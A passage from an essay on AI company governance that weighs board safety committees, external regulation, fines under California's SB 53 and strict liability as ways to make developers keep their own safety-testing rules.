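The proposal would put better people in charge of interpreting a safety rule, but it would not bind the company to the rule. The committee only recommends a framework, so the rest of the board could reject it or weaken it later. OpenAI's safety committee formally has more power, because it can block the company's decisions. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the venture capitalists' trade association publish a list of board candidates. This would help start-ups find experts, but directors who want to stay on the list may hesitate to cost investors money. A state mandate would at least cover competing companies incorporated in that state, unless they reincorporated elsewhere.

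Strine wants boards to have a specialised committee too, separate from the audit committee, to oversee legal compliance and protect the people their business affects. But he puts more weight on external regulation. He compares competition without it to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. Regulation answers the objection about unguarded rivals better than any single company's promise can, because a regulator can require every company to run the same test. Strine recognises that companies can move to lenient countries and spend money to influence lawmakers, so he calls for international cooperation and limits on corporate political spending.

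Some laws already enforce developers' own promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Fines make a promise more expensive to break while the promise is in force. They may also lead companies to promise less, or to amend a rule before breaking it, so a protected procedure for weakening the rule would still be useful.

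Strine would also make companies pay for the harm their AI causes. He leans toward strict liability at first, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Later, companies might escape liability if they had reliable evidence that their systems were safe. In the earlier example, a developer liable for all the harm would face an expected bill of $200 million for a release that earned $50 million. Its shareholders would then want the testing rule for their own sake.

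Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer were worth only $500 million, a 10 percent chance of losing everything would cost its shareholders an expected $50 million, which is what the early release would earn. They would have no financial reason to prefer the test, even though outsiders would bear an expected $150 million of unpaid harm. Strine proposes holding parent companies liable and, if none can pay, the individual investors.
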